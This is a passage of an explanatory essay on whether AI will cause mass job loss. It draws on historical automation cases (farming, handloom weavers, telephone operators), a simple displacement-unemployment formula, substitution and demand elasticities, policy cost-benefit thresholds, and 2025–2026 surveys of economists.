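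Edlich and Slok (2026), of the asset manager Apollo, found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth in occupations with high AI use was 6.7 percent lower after 2023, with no detectable change in employment, which would suggest a labour supply elasticity close to zero. However, the drop was 24.3 percent for service workers and not significant for the highest earners. Chatbots seem unlikely to harm the pay of service workers so much more than that of well-paid office workers, so something other than AI probably explains much of the drop.

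Genre and Parpais report that French firms expect AI to raise their productivity over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but do not expect to cut their selling prices significantly. If the firms are right, customers would have little reason to buy more, even where demand is elastic.

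## Earlier technological revolutions and the burden of proof

The employment data since 2022 fit both no job loss and a loss as large as current AI use could cause, so many people rely on the longer record of automation instead. In 2025 Goldman Sachs wrote that predictions of machines reducing the need for human labour "have a long history but a poor track record", a line that appears in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. The argument behind it has three steps:

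1. Past waves of automation did not cause lasting mass unemployment.
2. AI is the same kind of technology.
3. Anyone who predicts mass job loss from AI therefore has to bring the evidence, and until they do, everyone else can assume it won't happen.

Whether history supports this depends on how technological unemployment is defined. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, examined 153 articles in leading economics journals that use the term and found that few define it precisely. Some economists use it when a single occupation loses jobs, and others only when the national unemployment rate rises. Few say how long the effect has to last. The same evidence can confirm or refute the claim that a machine caused unemployment, depending on the definition.

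The most alarming forecasts concern the national unemployment rate. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could raise US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The US rate has stayed above 10 percent for an extended period only once, in the Great Depression, which economists mostly blame on a collapse in spending and on bank failures. By that standard, no wave of automation has caused lasting mass unemployment in the United States, though several badly hurt the people whose work was automated.

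### Farm work

Farming is the best example in support of the reassuring view. It employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000. Somebody in 1900 could have correctly predicted that machines would eliminate nearly all farm jobs and still been wrong to conclude that more than a third of workers would end up without work.

*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) uses census records to show that farming's share of jobs fell by about 4 percentage points a decade, from above 40 percent in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970. Farm machinery spread slowly. In the 1860s farmers began to thresh grain with steam engines, which made the work more than a hundred times as productive, but adoption took another half-century. Farmers finished mechanising only after companies began to sell tractors with internal combustion engines in the late 1910s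 and early 1920s.

A simple formula shows why this caused so little unemployment:

added unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × average years they spend out of work

Farming lost about 0.4 percent of the national workforce each year. If farmers had dismissed all those workers, and each had taken a full year to find another job, the unemployment rate would have been only about 0.4 percentage points higher.

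Many farmers never lost a job as farming declined. Farming's share of employment fell by 20 to 25 percent of its own level each decade, or 2.2 to 2.8 percent a year. If people work for 40 years, about 2.5 percent of them retire each year, so most of the decline could have happened because farmers' children chose other work. Those children usually had to move to a city to find it, and Deming and colleagues point out that their figures leave out the disruption this caused.

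### Handloom weavers and British wages

The weavers of early industrial Britain fared much worse. Mechanised spinning first made yarn cheap and raised demand for handloom weavers. Factories with power looms then needed fewer weavers, paid them less and put them to work in dangerous conditions. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) found that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton had become one of the country's largest industries. Between 1806 and 1820 the real wages of handloom weavers fell by more than half.

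Starting in Nottinghamshire in 1811, some textile workers, known as Luddites, smashed knitting frames, cloth-finishing machines and power looms. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The handloom weavers had good reason to fear for their own trade, although "Luddite" now means someone with an unreasonable fear of technology.

Most of the weavers did not become unemployed. According to Diplomatic Courier, hundreds of thousands stayed in the trade while their pay collapsed, because power looms needed few workers and the British economy created too few other well-paid jobs until railway building took off in the 1830s. Their labour supply was inelastic, so they lost pay instead of jobs, and a count of the unemployed would have missed most of the harm. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He changed his mind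 after seeing what happened to the weavers, according to MIT Stone Center (2026).

The power loom probably does not explain the whole fall in handloom weavers' earnings before 1820. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 14,000 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers in that year. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and many newcomers had entered the trade while it paid well, which probably also pushed earnings down.

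Wages stagnated far beyond weaving. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. If both figures are right, wages' share of output fell by almost a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.46 = 0.77). Allen named these decades "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

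Historians disagree about the cause. Allen argues that new machines made capital scarce and very profitable, so its owners took most of the gains until they had invested enough for wages to catch up. The supply of capital plays a similar role in the scenarios for 2030 that Korinek and colleagues modelled. Acemoglu and Johnson, drawing on the historian E. P. Thompson, put more weight on power in the workplace. In their account, automation pushed people into factories where they were closely supervised and had little freedom, and wages rise only when new tasks or growing industries need more workers and those workers can bargain for a share of the gains.

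Other historians point to the wars with France, which raised taxes and food prices until 1815, and to the English population, which roughly doubled over the period. Gregory Clark, using different price data, found that wages began to rise earlier and grew faster, which would make the pause much shorter. But if Allen's figures are roughly right, automation can leave total employment intact and still bring workers very little for 60 years, which is longer than most working lives.

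### Telephone operators

American telephone exchanges offer a cleaner test than the weavers, because machines took over one well-defined task in one city at a time. Operators used to connect each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In the 1920s this was among the most common jobs for young American women, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Between 1920 and 1940, more than half of the network switched to dial telephones, which let callers connect their own calls. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) uses census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not.

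When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered. The job accounted for about 2 percent of employment in this group, but because most operators soon left, the change may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the age groups most affected. Young women's overall employment rate did not fall, however, as more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after a switch, which suggests that employers found other work for women who would have become operators.

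Women who already worked as operators did worse. By the next census, those in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those elsewhere, a drop of about a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those who were still working had moved to occupations that typically paid 5 percent less, while operators in other cities had moved to occupations that typically paid 8 percent more.

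Since 2022 the pattern has been the reverse, with fewer young people entering exposed occupations while experienced staff have kept their jobs. The telephone case suggests that young people who miss out on one kind of first job can find another. But the offices that hired typists in 1930 needed people for work that machines could not do, and AI can now do much of the clerical work that today's beginners might turn to instead.

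The recovery also depended on local conditions. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, and in those dominated by manufacturing, which employed mostly men, automating the exchange reduced young women's employment. AT&T also planned each switch well in advance and newspapers reported it, so girls near working age had time to train for something else.

AT&T was slow to adopt mechanical switching. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, note that inventors had developed it in the 1880s. AT&T began to replace its operators only in the late 1910s and finished nearly a century after the invention.

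### The automation scare of the 1960s

In February 1961, at the end of a recession, *Time* magazine published a story headed "The Automation Jobless". It reported that machines were eliminating factory jobs and had begun to eliminate office jobs, and that new industries employed too few unskilled people to make up for the losses. People have much the same fears about AI today.

President Johnson's commission concluded in 1966 that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It accepted that technology helps determine which places, industries and people lose jobs. But it thought overall demand for goods and services did far more than technology to determine how many people were affected, how long they stayed unemployed and how hard newcomers found it to get work.

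The fear of permanent mass joblessness proved wrong. Deming and colleagues note that a substantially larger share of the population works now than in 1964, partly because many more women have paid jobs. Office employment, which *Time* expected to shrink next, kept growing until about 1980. The magazine was right that unskilled factory work would shrink. Autor shows that the share of workers who were machine operators and labourers fell sharply between 1940 and 1980, while demand for clerks, technicians and professionals grew.

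### The pace of past change

Deming and colleagues also measured how quickly the mix of American jobs has changed since 1880. They sorted occupations into 20 broad groups and, for each decade, added up the changes in every group's share of employment, counting gains and losses alike. For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment between 2012 and 2022, adding 1.7 points to the total, and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding another 1.4.

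The mix of occupations changed most between 1940 and 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's share fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways, and professional and office work grew quickly. Workers still had good prospects in those decades, so rapid change need not be harmful when other employers are expanding. The mix changed least between 1990 and 2017, when computers and the internet spread through offices. However, these figures cover only twenty broad groups, so they leave out changes within a group, such as a typist becoming a data-entry clerk.

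Individual technologies took decades to spread. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, but only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting in 1899, and in the early 1920s only half of factory capacity ran on electricity. Electric motors paid off only after owners reorganised factories that had been laid out around a central steam engine and heavy driveshafts. Deming and colleagues therefore expected in 2024 that any disruption from AI would unfold over many decades, but they saw signs that change was speeding up again. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although total employment had grown by more than 19 million.

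The earlier formula shows how much the pace matters for AI.

| Workers displaced each year | Average time to find new work | Added unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (farming's pace) | 6 months | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 6 months | 0.5 points |
| 1% | 2 years | 2 points |
| 5% | 6 months | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 points |

Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, as in the second row. Amodei's forecast would require conditions like those in the last row. Moving from the second row to the last is more plausible than it looks, because people take longer to find work when many others have lost their jobs at the same time. The formula also leaves out people who stop looking for work and people who, like the handloom weavers, keep working for much less pay.

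### Whether AI resembles earlier machines

When engines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed dexterity, eyesight and thought. Computers then took over routine tasks, and people moved to non-routine ones. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI could do to intelligence what the industrial revolution did to brute strength, which lost its economic value once machines were stronger than people. If machines learn faster than people, they could also take over new jobs, which Korinek says would leave displaced workers with "nothing to switch to".

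*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) summarises related reasons given by Amodei. He argues that earlier technologies improved over decades, affected particular industries and still needed people to load and operate the machines. AI has improved greatly within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, and developers keep fixing its weaknesses.

These arguments weaken the inference from history, because people still did most kinds of thinking better than machines in every earlier case, including tractors, power looms and dial telephones. Those cases cannot show what happens when people lose that advantage.

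The record also contains fewer independent cases than the long list of failed predictions suggests. In 1978, for example, the BBC programme *Horizon* warned that microchips would eliminate millions of jobs, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). Many other people made the same prediction about the same chips, so all of these failed predictions count as one case.

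The fact that a handful of earlier technologies did not lead to lasting mass unemployment can't justify near certainty that AI won't. Suppose steam, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer count as four separate cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened in n trials, puts the chance for the next trial at 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is one in six after four cases and one in twelve after ten. These figures are poor forecasts because the rule ignores everything else known about AI.

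People who expect AI to follow the old pattern have three main replies. One is that firms will adopt it slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil quotes, expect transformative effects to take decades. They argue that AI's reliability has improved much less than its abilities. If a model is right 99 percent of the time but nobody knows which answers are wrong, a person may still have to check them all. Firms also need to redesign how they work, as factory owners did for electricity.

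The second reply is that bottleneck tasks will remain, such as physical work, winning a client's trust and taking responsibility for the result. The third is that people will want more, as they have whenever incomes have risen so far.

The reply about wants has the longest record behind it, but wants create jobs only when people rather than machines do the work of satisfying them. The reply about bottlenecks looks strong for hands-on work in unpredictable places but much weaker for mental work, where AI has already matched several abilities that economists expected to stay human. Adoption has been slow so far, and people still use generative AI for only a small part of their working time.

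Tests of AI's abilities give very different impressions of how ready it is. In March 2026 expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's on 83 percent of sampled tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of work products. That month, the best AI system matched the human standard on only about 4 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, many of which would take a person several days. Newer models have superseded both systems, but a model can evidently do well on separate, clearly specified tasks long before it can complete whole projects.

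However, AI may spread much faster than electricity did. Firms can use it on computers they already own, without rebuilding a factory, and AI can write much of the software that connects it to their work.

Farming's share of American jobs fell by 4 percentage points a decade, so it took about 75 years to fall by 30 points, and farmers' children had time to choose other careers. In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues modelled, AI does 30 percent of people's previous work by the start of 2030, about seven years after ChatGPT's release. Only about a sixth of a workforce retires in that time. The scenario is an assumption and not a forecast. If AI takes 40 years to do 30 percent of the work, the comparison with farming becomes reassuring again.

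### Who has to prove what

Courts set the burden of proof according to how much harm a mistake would do. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because most people think it worse to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. In a dispute over money, a claimant usually only has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. Forecasting has no similar reason to favour one side, so someone who puts the chance of mass job loss at 2 percent should have to justify that number just as much as someone who puts it at 50 percent.

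A prediction that AI will do no lasting harm also needs evidence, because it implies that new demand, new kinds of work or spending elsewhere will make up for whatever AI displaces. Chandar points out that "no change" in employment, taken literally, has no chance of coming true, and suspects that economists who choose this answer mean either a very small change or great uncertainty. A very small change would be reassuring, but predicting one requires evidence. Uncertainty is a reason to consider several outcomes.

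History places some burden of proof on people who predict mass job loss from AI. Overall employment survived the loss of almost all farm work, so they need to explain why AI is different. Their answer is that machines may soon do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. The failure of past predictions does not help settle whether this is true, and neither does the lack of visible job losses since 2022, which fits either view.

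Policy needs a different standard, because a government can reasonably prepare for something it considers unlikely. A measure is worth its cost when

probability of mass job loss × loss the measure would prevent > cost of the measure

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Worthwhile if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on jobs and prices | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |
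| Wage insurance and training, ready to expand | $20 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| Slowing the use of AI across the economy | $400 billion | $500 billion | 80% |

The figures only illustrate the method, but the order of the thresholds is likely to hold. Data collection is cheap and useful whatever happens. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to worse-paid jobs, would also help workers displaced for other reasons. Restricting AI would do a lot of harm if the danger turned out to be small, because people would lose cheaper services and faster research. Restrictions might not even protect workers, who would still compete with automated firms in other countries.

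The arithmetic also treats a dollar lost by a displaced clerk as equal to a dollar gained by a shareholder. A government that cares more about the clerk's dollar would act at a lower probability. A programme that takes three years to set up also has to start three years before people need it. Korinek argued in July 2026 that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

Sixty years ago, Johnson's commission did not think that automation threatened employment in general, but it took the disruption to particular workers seriously. It therefore recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family, government jobs for the long-term unemployed and two years of free college or vocational training. Tawil likewise proposes better data, wage insurance and trials of applied training, arguing that they make sense whichever forecast is right.

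### What each side would have to show

The disagreement comes down to a few measurable quantities, most of which earlier formulas already contain.

| Quantity | To predict mass job loss | To predict no lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | It does nearly every task in many occupations, including the last few | People keep important tasks in most occupations for decades |
| Speed | Firms displace several percent of all workers a year | Retirement and ordinary job changes absorb most of the displacement |
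| Substitution (σ) and product demand (ε) | σ exceeds ε in most of the large industries that AI affects | ε exceeds σ there, or customers spend their savings on work that people do |
| Labour supply | Displaced workers have few other jobs to move to, and pay does not fall enough to keep them employed | Workers can move without losing much pay |
| New work | Machines learn it before people can | People do most of it |

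Even a modest gap between σ and ε can shrink employment quickly if AI gets cheaper fast. If machines account for 30 percent of an industry's costs and their price falls by 30 percent a year, the earlier formula implies that employment shrinks by about 5 percent a year when σ exceeds ε by roughly 0.5. That requires a σ of about 0.7 if demand is as unresponsive to price as it became for cotton, steel and cars, with ε near 0.2, and a σ of about 2 if ε is 1.5.

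Gechert and colleagues put σ for ordinary machines at about 0.3, which is too low for a loss of this size in either case. People who predict mass job loss therefore have to show that AI replaces workers more easily than older machines did. That is plausible for software that can do a whole task alone, and the fall in freelance work supports it, but nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI. People who predict no lasting loss have to show either that σ will stay low as AI improves or that demand for the services it affects is elastic, and economists have hardly measured that elasticity of demand.

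Mass job loss across the economy would also require that people who leave shrinking industries cannot find work in growing ones. If pay is free to fall, nearly everyone could stay employed while many people became much poorer, as the weavers did, so predicting that jobs will survive does not show that workers will be all right.

### Where economists stand

Economists mostly expect AI to raise productivity but disagree about jobs. On the *Wall Street Journal* panel mentioned earlier, five members predicted a net loss of jobs, eight predicted no change and two predicted net growth. The five who predicted a loss were Chandar, Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers, and all of them expected AI to replace workers more than complement them. The question gave no clear time horizon, so some of the panel may have disagreed only about timing.

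Economists are more cautious when a question sets a time limit. In May 2026 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked US economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Chicago Booth Review reports that, with answers weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 percent agreed. They were more worried about pay. More than half thought AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and 13 percent disagreed.

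Economists expect very little change in employment over a single year. In a mid-2026 Indeed Hiring Lab survey, 52 percent of the economists on the panel expected AI to reduce US employment at least mildly over the next year, 35 percent expected a gain and 13 percent expected no effect. On average, the panel forecast that unemployment would rise only from 4.29 percent in July 2026 to 4.38 percent in June 2027.

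The most detailed survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 47 percent chance of moderate progress by 2030, in which AI can do coding tasks that take a person five days and robots can do basic household jobs. They gave a 14 percent chance of rapid progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people.

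| Economists' median forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|
| Annual economic growth in 2050 | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation in 2030 | 59.1% |
| Labour force participation in 2050 | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 | 80% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, was 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists attribute about half of its expected fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI, but they expect unemployment of only about 6 percent. Most of the people affected would stop looking for work, so the unemployment rate would again reflect little of the change.

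The median economist expects more than half of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 even if robots can do almost every factory task faster than people by 2030. Many of those surveyed gave slow adoption and shortages of chips and energy as reasons for cautious growth forecasts. Their forecasts were also very uncertain, with 80 percent ranges of 45.5 to 61 percent for labour force participation in 2050 and 1 to 7 percent for growth. The survey closed seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so economists might now give rapid progress more than a 14 percent chance.

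Asked which occupations would lose jobs by 2030, economists put clerical workers, assemblers and machine operators near the top of the list, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. They rated blue-collar occupations as more likely to shrink than white-collar ones. This ranking is closer to the pattern of job losses over the past 40 years than to AI exposure scores, which are highest for work done at a computer.

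Economists agree more about how policy should respond to AI than about what its effects will be. In the same survey, 72 percent supported retraining for people leaving occupations at high risk of automation. They thought this would raise labour force participation by about 1 percentage point if AI progress were rapid, but gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. A government job guarantee had the support of 14 percent of economists, compared with 57 percent of the public.

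On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signers wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and far faster, and that the risks include large-scale job displacement. They called for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

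Two days later nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right. Some were executives at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which benefit when people believe AI is powerful, and Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. But most signers had no such interest, and they did not commit to a forecast, because every sentence about the future contains "may" or "could".

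Acemoglu also signed. In late 2024 he had estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5 percent of jobs within a decade.
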